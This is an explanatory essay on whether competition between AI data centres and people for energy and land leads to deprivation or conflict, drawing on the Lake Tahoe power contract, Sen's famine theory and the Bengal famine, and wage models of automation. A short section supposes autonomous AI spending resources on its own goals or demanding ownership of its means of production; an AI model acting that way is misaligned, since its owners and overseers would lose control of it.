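# How economic and political institutions affect whether competition for resources between AI and people becomes conflict

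## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and people need some of the same scarce resources, above all energy and land. The data centres that run AI systems take up land and use electricity that homes, farms and factories could otherwise use. Whether this competition could leave people without essentials, or lead to violence, is a question for economics and political science as much as for engineering. One answer is that the outcome depends on institutions, not on scarcity alone. Institutions are the enforced rules of ownership, exchange, transfer and government, together with the bodies that apply them, such as courts, regulators and tax offices.

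### Lake Tahoe's electricity

Liberty Utilities, a private company, sells electricity to about 49,000 customers on the California side of Lake Tahoe, a mountain resort area on the Nevada border. Its solar plants in Nevada supply about a quarter of the power, and it buys the rest from a Nevada utility, NV Energy. *Lake Tahoe isn’t sure where it’s power will come from* (Carollo, 2026) reported that Liberty told regulators in March 2026 that NV Energy would stop selling to it. By then, NV Energy had received requests, driven by data centres, that would triple its peak capacity. Liberty has hardly any connection to the grid that serves most of California, so Tahoe's homes, hotels and ski lifts depend on the same northern Nevada system that the data centres want to join.

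The two companies disagree about the cause. In *Resolution E-5458* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates Liberty, followed Liberty's account and attributed NV Energy's decision to the new demand. "Data centers did not influence this decision," an NV Energy spokeswoman told the trade magazine T&D World in *Are Lake Tahoe Residents Really Losing Electricity Supply to Data Center Hyperscalers?* She said the arrangement dated from 2009 and both sides had always meant it to be temporary. The regulator's record partly supports each account. A small-business group pointed to a 2024 filing in which NV Energy already planned to end the service in 2025. But NV Energy kept extending the contract, most recently in an agreement that the commission approved in January 2026, and Liberty believes another extension would have followed if the data centres had not come.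 Both accounts may be partly right, because a temporary contract gave NV Energy the right to leave and the new demand may have made leaving worthwhile.

Tahoe's households will probably pay higher prices for electricity. *What's really going on with Tahoe's power situation?* (Laschinsky, 2026) found residential rates of 41 to 46 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 12 to 15 cents in January 2018. That rise came before the contract was lost, so the loss cannot explain it, but any further increase will add to bills that are already high. South Lake Tahoe's mayor expects a further increase. California's Public Advocate's Office, which represents ratepayers, warned the commission that Liberty was bargaining under duress and might lock in high prices for five years. In response, the commission cut the minimum contract length from five years to eighteen months and required Liberty to submit the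 final prices for approval. *Competitive bidding window for new Liberty energy supplier has closed* (Peterson, 2026) reports that bidding had closed by December with "strong interest" from suppliers. Liberty expects the new supply to begin in 2028, and both companies say that nobody will lose service.

Existential pressure means loss of access to essentials severe enough to threaten a population's survival or its ability to sustain its numbers. A high bill does not meet that definition, and nothing that does has happened at Tahoe. Kenya's president, William Ruto, described something closer to it when he explained why his country had reconsidered a data centre planned by Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. In remarks quoted in Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*, he said the project would have needed a third of Kenya's roughly 3,000 megawatts,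 and that switching it on would have meant shutting off power for half the country. His figures are rough, and Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, gave another reason for the delay: the government had not met Microsoft's demand for guaranteed annual capacity payments. The project stalled and the country kept its power. Even a blackout on that scale would have amounted to existential pressure only if it had lasted and had also stopped water pumps, hospitals and food storage from working.

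Conflict, the remaining outcome, is an attempt to settle a dispute over resources by force. Votes, lawsuits and peaceful protest are disputes within the rules, and so are the written objections that three groups filed against Liberty's plan. A shooting in Indianapolis in April 2026 was conflict. Someone fired 13 shots at the front door of a city councilman, Ron Gibson, while he and his eight-year-old son were at home, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", AP (2026) reported. Neither was hurt. Police believed it was an "isolated, targeted incident", according to WFYI (2026), a local broadcaster. The case is small, but it helps distinguish conflict from the other outcomes because it happened without a famine or general blackout. Tahoe's objectors kept to writing to the regulator even though electricity rates there had roughly tripled in eight years.

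### Five premises

The claim that institutions decide which of these outcomes occurs rests on five premises.

1. AI and people need some of the same scarce inputs.
2. Scarcity alone neither starves people nor makes them fight.
3. People's access to what they need depends on wages, property and transfers.
4. These last only while political power upholds them.
5. Force becomes likely when the losers cannot get a reliable settlement within the rules.

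For premise 1, a contested input is a scarce resource that both AI systems and people use, so that more for one leaves less for the other, at least for a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) names land, energy and raw materials as such resources. Some of what AI needs, such as computing power, falls outside the definition. The economics writer Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that computing power limits only AI, because human brains and muscles don't use it, whereas both AI and people use energy.

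The qualification "at least for a time" matters for electricity because a new power station or a change of season can end a local shortage. Liberty's demand peaks at 141 megawatts on winter nights, when utilities whose customers run air conditioning in summer have power to spare. Land, by contrast, is what economists call a fixed factor, an input whose total supply cannot readily be increased. Its owner collects rent, which is income from owning a scarce factor rather than from working. When data-centre companies bid for a site, the rent rises, which benefits the landowner at the tenant farmer's expense.

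A person's subsistence level is the resources they need to survive, and an AI system's is the resources needed to keep it running and replace it when it wears out. Defenders of Premise 2 should admit that if a country's total food supply falls below what its people need to survive, and nobody can bring in more, no law will feed all of them. The premise concerns the much wider range of cases in which there is enough to go round and some people still go without. Tahoe is one of these cases, because the end of the contract changes who has a right to the power plants' output without destroying any plant.

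The economist Amartya Sen, who studied famines, gave such rights a name that suits premise 3. A person's entitlement is the set of goods that he or she can legally obtain through ownership, work, trade or transfers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, break a country's disposable income into much the same parts. With the tax terms left out and the letters simplified, their equation is:

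Income = (1 − f)rK + wH + (1 − g)pA + T

K is the country's physical capital, and r is what each unit of it earns. H is human mental work, and w is the wage. A is the quantity of AI services, p is their price, and T is transfers such as a basic income. Outsiders own a share f of the capital and a share g of the AI, and their earnings from both leave the country. If AI takes over the work that people now sell, wH shrinks, and people have to live on what they own or on T. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to gradually stop being the main way of distributing income. They point out that wages would be hard to replace in this role because everybody has one brain, while a few people can own most of the machines.

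The equation adds up money for the country as a whole, so it leaves out how that money is divided among people and what it buys. Both matter to a poor household. A family whose income rises by a tenth while its food and electricity double in price is worse off. Kulveit and colleagues make a related distinction between people who keep their purchasing power but lose their share of economic influence, and people who struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Only the second group faces existential pressure.

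Premise 4 starts from the fact that a legal right is worth little unless someone will enforce it. Liberty has an agreement, under federal jurisdiction, to use NV Energy's transmission lines until 2048, and without it a new supplier could not get electricity to Tahoe. Wages, pensions and title deeds also depend on enforcement. Smith thinks that if AI's owners bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food, most governments would cap AI's use of resources or tax the owners. That is a reasonable expectation of today's governments, but it assumes they would keep answering to ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would once states no longer need those people's labour.

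Premise 5 depends mostly on the word "reliable". A town might agree to give up farmland for a data centre in exchange for a yearly payment. Both sides gain if the payments continue. But once the data centre is built, the owner may be able to stop paying, and if no court would make him pay, the town may prefer to block the site by force while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot be relied on to keep it later. Tahoe's residents are better protected, because they can object again when Liberty submits its contracts, and the commission must find the prices just and reasonable before approving them. Indianapolis had an elected council and working courts, and someone still used a gun. One gunman is weak evidence against a premise about what is likely, but the case shows that open channels will not stop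 every act of violence.

### Who would be fighting whom

All the cases so far involve owner-run AI, meaning that people or companies direct the AI's use of resources and receive its income. When a data centre outbids a town for power, for example, any conflict is between people. Autonomous AI, which is hypothetical at present, would control resources and spend them on its own goals. One of Smith's worries about the future is that AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production, and he acknowledges that his optimism about jobs assumes people own the AI and receive its profits.

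A company may let an AI system choose its suppliers and make its investments, and the system is still owner-run as long as people set its purposes, can overrule it, and receive the profits. But if it made too many decisions too quickly for anyone to check, the owners might lose control of the spending but keep the income for some years. The system would then fit neither definition well.

Whether AI is run by its owners or autonomous may make no difference to household incomes. Growiec and colleagues treat foreign owners and autonomous AI as the same case, because either way the money falls under f and g and the domestic population does not receive it. But the difference matters a great deal for the danger of violence. Foreign shareholders have property that a government can tax or seize, they can sign treaties through their own governments, and they also lose from a war. Nobody knows whether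 an autonomous AI could make a binding promise, or what a court could take from it if it broke one. The historical evidence on scarcity and violence is about people dealing with other people, so it applies directly to owner-run AI but only by analogy to autonomous AI.

### Two rival views

Some people would reject the claim because they think institutions merely reflect who is strongest. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues that justice is whatever serves the stronger party, and many later writers have held that laws reflect the balance of power and change with it. On this view, institutions don't determine anything, because whatever made one side stronger has already determined both the rules and the result. The Tahoe case fits this view well enough. Liberty, a small utility, had its cheap contract until larger buyers arrived. The mayor of South Lake Tahoe had no notice before the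 public announcement, and although California's regulator set terms for Liberty's search for a new supplier, it did not make NV Energy keep selling.

Part of this is already in Premise 4, which makes rights depend on political power. The remaining dispute is whether rules, once they exist, have effects of their own. They might let many weak people act together who otherwise couldn't, or continue to bind a powerful company for years after it has outgrown the bargain that produced them. We can test this by comparing places where power is distributed similarly but the rules differ. If people fare equally badly in all of them, the sceptics are right and the claim should be about power, but if they fare differently, the rules explain some of the difference.

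Others accept that institutions matter in general but think the competition will be unimportant, because supply will grow fast enough to meet the needs of both AI and people. High prices reward anyone who builds a power plant, and AI may help engineers design better ones. Ruto drew this conclusion from Kenya's difficulty, telling his audience that the country needed 10,000 megawatts, more than three times what it has (The Star, 2026). NV Energy is adding renewable plants and storage, and it is building Greenlink, a pair of high-voltage lines totaling about 585 miles. Tahoe's old contract ends when the western line is completed, and that line will also help Liberty reach other sellers. Smith adds that AI's demand for energy may be limited by a shortage of chips. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years with new generations of chips, by a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, so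 a shortage may hold AI back long before it could use the energy that people need.

This is a forecast about rates, and it could hold in one place and fail in another. CPUC expects the western Greenlink line to relieve only part of the congestion in northern Nevada. New lines and power stations take years to build, while people need heat and food every day, so anyone defending the view has to show that supply keeps pace throughout, not just that it catches up eventually. They also have to account for land, whose supply can seldom be increased, and for the chance that cheaper energy and chips would lead AI's owners to want more of both. If growth outruns demand by a wide margin, the five premises could all be true and have little practical importance.

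## How people can go without when there is enough

*Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) argues that "starvation is the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat", which the total amount of food in a country does not show. A bad harvest can leave people without enough, but so can a lost job, wages that lag behind prices, or other people growing rich enough to outbid them. Sen was objecting to the most common explanation of famine, which he called the food availability decline view. On that view, people starve because a drought or flood has destroyed crops and left the country with too little food to go round. Osmani, in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, recalls that Sen's argument caused a stir because it overturned such an old belief.

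### Endowments and the starvation set

Sen calls what a person owns their endowment. A peasant's endowment is land, labour and a few tools, while a landless labourer has little except labour. People can consume what they own, sell it, or use it to produce something else. The exchange entitlement of their endowment is the set of all the combinations of goods they could end up with. It depends on prices, wages, the availability of work, taxes and benefits, so it can shrink even if their endowment stays the same.

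In symbols, let x be a person's endowment, E(x) the set of bundles of goods that he or she can legally get in exchange for it, and F the set of bundles that contain enough food. If E(x) and F have no bundle in common, the person will starve unless someone gives charity. Sen calls the endowments for which this is true the starvation set:

S = {x : E(x) ∩ F = ∅}

A family can fall into the starvation set by losing part of its endowment, as when its cattle die or a moneylender takes its land. It can also fall in with its endowment intact, if prices change so that the same endowment no longer buys enough food. A labourer who could feed himself in December may be unable to in May, even though he is just as strong and skilled.

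For someone who lives by selling one thing, Sen simplifies this to a single ratio:

Most food obtainable = quantity sold × its price ÷ price of food

A barber can buy less food if he has fewer customers, or if rice becomes more expensive and haircuts do not. Sen calls this a trade entitlement failure. When farmers have less to eat because their own crops fail, he calls it a direct entitlement failure. The distinction explains why two equally poor people can face different risks. A sharecropper, who works someone else's land for part of the crop, can eat his share. A labourer on a money wage usually has a steadier income, but he is fully exposed to a jump in food prices.

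Both kinds of failure can follow a drought that barely reduces a country's food supply. Wollo was the worst-hit province in the Ethiopian famine of 1972–74, which killed between 50,000 and 200,000 people by the estimates Sen cites. Using a government crop survey and assuming that the worst-affected districts had produced nothing, Sen still estimated national output at only about 7 per cent below normal. Wollo's farmers had lost both their own food and the income to buy food from other provinces. Others blamed the province's poor roads for keeping food out, but Sen thought the loss of purchasing power was a better explanation.

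### Bengal in 1943

Several events gave people in Bengal, then a province of British India, reason to expect a shortage of rice. Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 cut off imports of Burmese rice. That October a cyclone struck the west of the province, and according to Bowbrick's *The Bengal Famine*, it killed 14,500 people and 190,000 cattle. Fungus then attacked the sodden crops. The winter harvest, which normally supplied nearly three quarters of Bengal's rice, was 17 per cent below the average of the previous four years. The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the deaths at about 1.5 million and blamed a serious shortage of rice. Sen calculated that the commission's method gives around three million deaths.

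He also tested the commission's explanation against its own figures. For each year he added up the previous December's winter harvest, that year's spring and autumn crops, and net imports. The total for 1943 was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent above 1941, when there had been no famine. He then made several corrections, choosing assumptions that favoured the commission. He added wheat, assumed that the population was growing at more than twice the census rate, and left out the extra grain that arrived late in 1943. Food supply per head in 1943 was still about 7 per cent higher than in 1941. Nobody had measured the stocks people carried over from earlier years, so he compared two-year and three-year averages and again found no sign of a remarkable shortage.

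Prices and wages changed far more than supply. In Calcutta a maund of rice, about 82 pounds, cost 13 to 14 rupees in December 1942, 21 in March 1943, more than 30 in May and 37 in August. Sen used the log books of a farm and a dairy to work out the daily wages of unskilled male labourers around the market town of Bolpur. By May 1943 rice there cost more than five times as much as in December 1941, while the wage had risen by 35 per cent, so a day's work bought about a quarter as much rice as before. By summer, the price a barber charged for a haircut bought less than a fifth as much.

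The victims were largely the people one would expect from those ratios. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and colleagues surveyed 386 villages and found that 9.6 per cent of fishing families, 4.6 per cent of agricultural labourers' families, and 1.3 per cent of peasant and sharecropper families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. A smaller survey of five villages in Faridpur district found that the famine had wiped out 40 per cent of labourers' families and 6 per cent of peasant and sharecropper families.

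Calcutta's regular residents mostly escaped the famine. The city produced much of India's war equipment, and the government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. Hungry villagers walked to the city for relief, and in October 1943 relief organisations disposed of 3,363 bodies from its streets. Sen calls the disaster a "boom famine". The government was paying for military construction largely by printing money, which raised the incomes of soldiers, builders and workers in war industries. Most farm labourers did not share in the boom but had to buy rice at the prices it caused.

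In Sen's account, speculation was helping to push up the price of rice by early 1943. The price had more than doubled in a year, and traders in Calcutta could borrow at about 7 per cent, so anyone who expected it to keep rising had good reason to hold on to rice. Farmers and traders kept back more of the winter crop than usual, so the amount reaching the market fell exceptionally, although production had fallen only moderately. Other provinces had banned rice exports, so Bengal's high price could not draw in grain from them.

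### The dispute over the harvest

The economist Peter Bowbrick has disputed this account for forty years. Bowbrick (1986) presented his argument in *The causes of famine* as a refutation of Sen's theory. When another paper suggested that the dispute was largely about words, Bowbrick (2026) replied in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper* that "nothing could be further from the truth".

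One critic, writing to The New York Review of Books, argued that most of the crop figures Sen used were forecasts. The figures in the commission's tables were calculated by multiplying the area under rice by the yield that officials expected per acre, so they could have left out damage that reduced the final harvest. Sen pointed to other data in the tables, but the critic replied that these covered too small a part of the crop to matter. If the critic is right, Sen's corrections do not solve the problem, because they still rely on the doubtful yields.

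Another criticism is about the size of the price rise. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, Bowbrick asks how good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could multiply the price of grain for 60 million people by between four and twenty. People with more money eat more rice, but only up to a point. Sen's account also includes withheld stocks, which could have pushed the price much further, but there is little evidence of them.

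In *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* (2008), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda looked for evidence of hoarding during the Bengal famine of 1943. That summer the government searched villages and then Calcutta for hidden rice. It recorded more than 300,000 tons in the districts, which officials described as ordinary stock with hardly any surplus, and found almost no hoards in the city. In July the authorities brought 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering, of which only 43 involved rice. Bengal's normal output gave each adult man less than 2,000 kilocalories a day, so even a modest shortfall would have been dangerous. Ó Gráda concludes that food was short, though nobody can now establish by how much.

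He nevertheless agrees with Sen that the shortfall alone would not have caused such a famine. The 1942 winter crop fell most in the west of Bengal, but about 65 per cent of the excess deaths were in the east. When he compared 24 districts statistically, the fall in farm output did not explain where death rates rose most. The test is weak because there are so few districts and the data are poor, but it counts against a simple link between lost crops and deaths. The evidence on occupations is less decisive than it may appear, because labourers would also have suffered more than rice growers if a failed harvest had caused the price rise. Peasants suffered too, and many of the 1.7 million land transfers in 1943 were by smallholders who needed cash for food.

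One merchant at the time estimated the shortage at a million tons, less than 2 per cent of India's cereal crop, which British officials put at 60 to 70 million tons. The government planned for other provinces to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in the year from December 1942, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. The war cabinet in London refused to divert enough ships to make up the difference, and Ó Gráda blames wartime priorities of this kind for the famine. Whether Bengal alone had enough food is still disputed. Across India as a whole, governments could have closed even a million-ton gap, though other provinces had shortages of their own.

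The belief that there was enough food also did harm. The war cabinet held that hoarding was causing the shortage and that imports would not cure it. Bowbrick argues in *Boat denial policy* that Bengal's government thought much as Sen later did and adopted the measures he recommends, and that famine followed. But the government never formally declared a famine, and a declaration would have obliged it to organise work and relief. Bengal's governor explained that it lacked the food for the required rations. People therefore need somebody able to deliver food as well as a claim to it, and Sen himself insists that ending a famine takes a large public supply of food, whatever caused it.

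### Food taken by force

Sen's definition covers only what people can obtain legally, so looting and robbery fall outside it. He admitted that his approach would be defective where they are important, but thought that most recent famines had happened under law and order. In Bengal, people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was guarding. Two later writers on African famines, Alex de Waal and Stephen Devereux, think the definition leaves out too much, because armies and militias have often caused hunger by raiding farms and blocking relief. De Waal also found that families in Darfur in the 1980s went hungry to keep the animals and seed they would need afterwards. Sen had noticed similar choices in India and suggested dealing with them by counting people's future entitlements as well as their present ones.

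Law and force are harder to separate when the government takes people's property. In 1942, under official orders, the authorities in Bengal removed about 40,000 tons of rice from coastal districts, along with boats that could carry more than ten people, to keep both from Japanese invaders. The orders deprived many fishermen of their living, which probably helps explain why fishing families had the highest rate of destitution in the village survey. An analysis of entitlements can record such a loss, but explaining it requires asking who had the power to give the orders.

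### A labourer and a richer buyer

A small example separates the effects of wages, property, transfers and rations. A labourer earns 10 a day and needs food that costs 6. A richer buyer then enters the market and the price rises to 12, although the harvest is unchanged. The labourer's wage now buys five sixths of the food he needs. The table shows the smallest version of each measure that would feed him, and what would happen if the price later rose to 18.

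| Measure | Just enough when food costs 12 | If food then costs 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage rise | Wage goes from 10 to 12 | He is 6 short |
| Plot of land | He grows a sixth of his food and buys the rest for 10 | He is 5 short |
| Cash transfer | He receives 2 a day | He is 6 short |
| Ration | He can buy a full day's food for 6 | He has 4 left |

A plot large enough to grow all his food would protect him from any rise in food prices, though not from drought. The wage rise and the transfer protect him only if someone keeps raising them in line with prices. The ration protects him whatever the market price, but somebody must supply the grain. If the government buys it at 12 and sells it to him at 6, it loses 6 a day.

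The table treats him as the only person who gets help. Suppose instead that there are 60 such labourers and the harvest provides 100 daily portions. At first the labourers buy 60 and the richer buyer takes 40. When the price reaches 12, the labourers' combined wages of 600 buy only 50, and the richer buyer takes the other 50. There is still enough food for every labourer, but they are ten portions short.

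If every labourer instead earns 12, together they can spend 720. But if the richer buyer insists on 50 portions at any price, the labourers will spend it all on the remaining 50, raising the price to 14.4 without getting any more food. A cash transfer of 2 each would fail in the same way, unless a tax on the richer buyer paid for it and made him buy less. Giving each labourer a plot of existing farmland that grows a sixth of his food moves ten portions to the labourers. A ration works if the government can secure 60 portions before the richer buyer buys them. With a fixed harvest, any measure that feeds the labourers must leave the richer buyer with less, unless more food comes from storage or elsewhere.

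Calcutta's food schemes were also a form of rationing, but they protected workers who were important to the war effort. Everyone else had to compete for the remaining rice. Rationing can therefore feed poor people or take food from them, depending on whom it covers.

### AI as the richer buyer

One way a person can lose entitlements while total supply stays the same, according to Sen, is for other groups to become richer and buy more food. A company that runs AI can have the same effect in the electricity market. If it outbids households for the output of existing power stations, a pensioner on a fixed income is in the labourer's position. A family with solar panels is closer to the sharecropper, since it owns part of what it consumes. AI companies don't need food to run their systems, so they would affect food prices by competing for the land and energy that farms need.

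In one respect, AI is a better example than Bengal's war workers of how some buyers can leave others without. Bowbrick's objection has force because people can eat only so much. A data-centre company has no such limit and can keep buying electricity for as long as the computing earns more than the power costs.

However, rice and electricity differ in how quickly their supply can grow. After a rice harvest, farmers cannot grow more until the next one, and Bengal's prices fell quickly once the new winter crop reached the markets late in 1943. A power company with idle plants can raise its output the same day. But once every plant is running at capacity, buyers have to wait for new plants and lines, which can take far longer to build than rice takes to grow. Electricity is also harder to store. Merchants can keep rice for months, which makes hoarding possible but also lets governments hold reserves.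 Most batteries hold only a few hours' supply, so power shortages tend to come at particular times, such as cold evenings. A data centre that shuts down for those hours may free enough power for the homes around it, whereas Bengal's labourers needed rice every day and would still have gone hungry if other buyers had stopped buying for a few hours.

Whether people go without also depends on what substitutes they have. People can replace rice with wheat, but nothing replaces food. Many households can heat with gas or wood, insulate their homes, or give up some uses of electricity, so they can cut back on electricity further than on food. The water pumps and hospitals they rely on cannot cut back as much.

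Sen warned that the simple ratio of wages to food prices would be grossly misleading for an industrialised country, where raw materials, intermediate products and ownership of assets matter more. Expensive electricity can raise food prices by making refrigeration and irrigation more expensive, and it can close factories, leaving their workers without wages. A data centre may also bring jobs and tax revenue that raise some local incomes. Whether a household is worse off depends on all of these changes together.

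Most rich countries also have welfare benefits, which rural Bengal lacked. Sen thought these benefits, more than average wealth, explained why rich countries had no famines, because many people in Britain and America would have starved during long unemployment without them. Such benefits would also help a household that lost a wage to AI while its electricity became more expensive. But a fixed payment, like the labourer's 2 a day, stops being enough when prices rise again.

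## Whether wages would still pay for what people need

Most people of working age live on wages. In the Bengal market town of Bolpur, wages rose by about a third while rice became more than five times as expensive, and labourers starved. AI could also push wages down by doing the same work for less. Some economists reply that people will always find paid work because of comparative advantage, a principle economists first used to explain trade between countries. They say this holds however good machines become.

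### A doctor who is worse than the machine

Workers have a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others do by spending their time on it, even if others are better at it. Noah Smith gives an example in Noahpinion in which a fixed amount of computing power can run an AI doctor for an hour. The AI's appointment is worth $1,000 and a human doctor's is worth $200, but the same computing power could run an AI electrical engineer that produces $2,000 of value. The owner of the computing power would want at least $2,000 to lend it to a clinic, and no patient would pay that for an appointment worth $1,000. The human doctor gives up far less by spending her hour on the patient, so the clinic hires her. She and the AI engineer together produce $2,200, compared with $1,000 if the AI saw the patient and she did nothing.

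The clinic hires her only because computing power is scarce. If there were much more of it, engineers would run out of problems worth $2,000, and owners would put the spare capacity to less valuable uses. The clinic could afford the AI once an hour of computing power was worth little enough elsewhere. Smith's argument therefore depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as computing power, whereas energy limits both.

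Some readers told Smith he had underestimated how cheap computing would become. He answered that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. But that protects wages only if supply never catches up with demand. If companies could always build another data centre at the same cost, they would keep building as long as an hour of AI earned more than it cost. Competition would bring the price of AI back down to that cost, however much demand had grown.

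### Working for fifty cents an hour

Suppose companies can expand AI capacity freely, and AI does for $0.50 what a person does in an hour. No employer will pay a person more than $0.50 for that hour. If she needs to earn $2 for every hour she works to live, her wage covers a quarter of her needs. She cannot make up the difference by working longer, because if she already works ten hours a day, she would need to work forty hours a day. She still has a comparative advantage in some kind of work, so employers will hire her, but at a wage too low to live on.

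In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked Korinek whether comparative advantage meant that machines would never replace human labour. Korinek replied that the theory shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but does not predict that the terms will be good enough for both to make a living. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for work whose results are easy to measure will fall towards the cost of computing. Pay for work that is hard to measure would rise with the productivity of the whole economy, but only until someone found a way to measure it.

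Cheap AI would also make many of the things she buys cheaper, so it matters what her $2 pays for. Suppose $0.20 of it pays for work (24 minutes at the AI's price) and $1.80 pays for land and energy. If land and energy were free, she could live on her $0.50 and have $0.30 left. If AI then became five times cheaper, her wage would fall to $0.10 and the work she buys would cost $0.04, so she could still live on her wage. But because land and energy cost $1.80, neither wage is enough. In this example, cheap AI makes her poor only because she also has to buy land and energy, which are scarce.

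AI companies' demand for land and energy could raise that $1.80 further. Higher energy prices would also make AI more expensive to run, which would let workers charge more. But this would close the gap only if an hour of AI work used considerably more land and energy than she needs to live.

When Smith reposted his 2024 essay in 2026, he added a clarification that fits this result. He now says the economic danger is less that AI will take all the jobs than that it will use too much land and energy, and that readers can see his essay as advocating some limit on data centres. The original essay already warned that if making more computing power took only more energy, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. It gave examples of markets sending local resources to rich people far away. Farming companies use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households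 short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

Smith and Korinek therefore disagree less than it first seems. Korinek says that a wage may not be enough to live on, and Smith clarifies when that is likely. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* objects that Smith's argument stops being economic at this point, because if AI could make better use of the inputs people need, people would depend on governments to reserve those inputs for them. The objection is correct, and it moves the question from premise 3, about wages and property, to premise 4, about political power.

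The same essay points out that human workers use up inputs too. Smith's doctor produces $200 an hour, but if she needs a consulting room and equipment that the clinic could rent to someone else for $250 an hour, the clinic loses money by employing her. She may also make mistakes that an AI would not, and explaining a task to her may take longer than an AI would need to finish it. For these reasons, she could be out of work even if computing power is scarce.

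### What happened to horses

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of workers to the recent decline of horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950, and 85 per cent by 1960.

An earlier machine, the steam engine, had replaced horses in one kind of work but created more of another. After a railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches between them fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways needed horses to carry passengers and goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Cars and tractors eventually replaced horses in nearly all their work, though slowly. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

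Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. In an example from the same essay, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up five ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up ten. A farmer with three acres to plough could use the tractor for all of them and haul 20 ton-miles with the rest of its day. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds ten ton-miles a day, and if hauling those earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

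The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to feed, so expensive food was not the main cause of their decline. Smith thinks the resources that mattered were urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses, both of which had become more profitable to use for other things. Cheaper food may therefore not protect people either, if housing and the other things they need become more expensive.

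Most farm horses did not go to slaughter. Inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1940, and less than half in any later year. Many of the others probably grew old and died, and their owners did not replace them. The human population could also shrink without a famine if wages were too low to raise children on, and that would also count as existential pressure.

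People differ from horses in three important ways. They own their own labour, whereas a horse's owner received whatever the horse earned and decided whether to keep the animal. Many people also own a home or shares, and people can elect governments that tax AI's owners or protect the supply of food. However, many people own little, and a vote helps only if the government acts on it.

People can also change occupation far more easily than horses could. The jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require a horse, and people may likewise keep jobs where customers want a human. But changing occupation helps only if other jobs pay enough, and it takes time. Smith worries that medicine might pass from people to AI and back within a decade, by which time the medical schools would have closed.

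### What models of full automation assume

Several economists have modelled what wages would be if AI could do all or nearly all work. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about bottlenecks, which are tasks that limit the whole economy's output when too little of them is done.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. His examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. In his model, machines eventually do some or all of the work in every bottleneck. Comparative advantage cannot reserve one for people, because the number of people is fixed. Everything else would grow while the output of that task stayed the same, until it became worth spending computing power on it too. People could then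 work alongside the machines, or do work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance. For people who do the same work as machines, pay has a simple formula:

Wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do the person's work

Other people earn less than this formula gives for their skills, because at a higher wage, automating their work would be cheaper. So the economy can keep growing after wages stop rising. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion brains would perform about 10²⁸, so labour's share of income would be close to zero.

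Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. A small, representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most to output, so these workers must have been adding at least as much outside the zone. But Restrepo says this proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for them. He expects limited harm because AI would help expand the supply of these inputs, and because the owners of land and other scarce inputs would earn more.

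Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect wages to collapse under full automation. In their model, tasks depend on one another, and wages are high while workers are scarce compared with machines. Automation at first raises wages, because workers become more valuable when machines do more of the tasks around them. Later it crowds workers into so few tasks that they are no longer scarce, and they earn only what it costs to have a machine do the same work. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent. In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output, as implied by the starting values, and ends at 0.5.

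This contradicts Restrepo less than it seems to. In Korinek and Suh's equations, 0.5 is also what workers would earn if they did every task without machines. Restrepo compares wages after AI with wages in an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start with workers who already benefit from machines. Total wages could therefore fall far below today's level and still be no lower than what people could earn without machines, which might be very little.

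Korinek and Suh also consider the case where some tasks are too complex for machines ever to do. If there are enough of these tasks, wages rise forever. A society could create a similar effect by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for people. But wages no longer rise forever when they add a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, to the model. More machines then have to share the same land and minerals, so each new machine adds less output and investors eventually stop adding them. Automation continues, and workers stop being scarce even though some tasks always remain for them. In a simulation where the fixed factor receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years, and workers are no longer scarce after 25.

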